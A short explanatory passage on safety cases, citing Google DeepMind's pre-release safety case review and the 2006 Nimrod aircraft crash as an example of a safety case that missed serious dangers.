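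A safety case makes assumptions like these visible, so outsiders can challenge them. Some AI developers have adopted the idea. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind said it reviews a safety case before releasing a model that reaches certain levels of dangerous capability.

People can write a safety case without looking hard for what could go wrong. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for that type of aircraft. An official review found that the work had missed serious dangers, partly because the people involved assumed that the aircraft must be safe after 30 years of successful flying.
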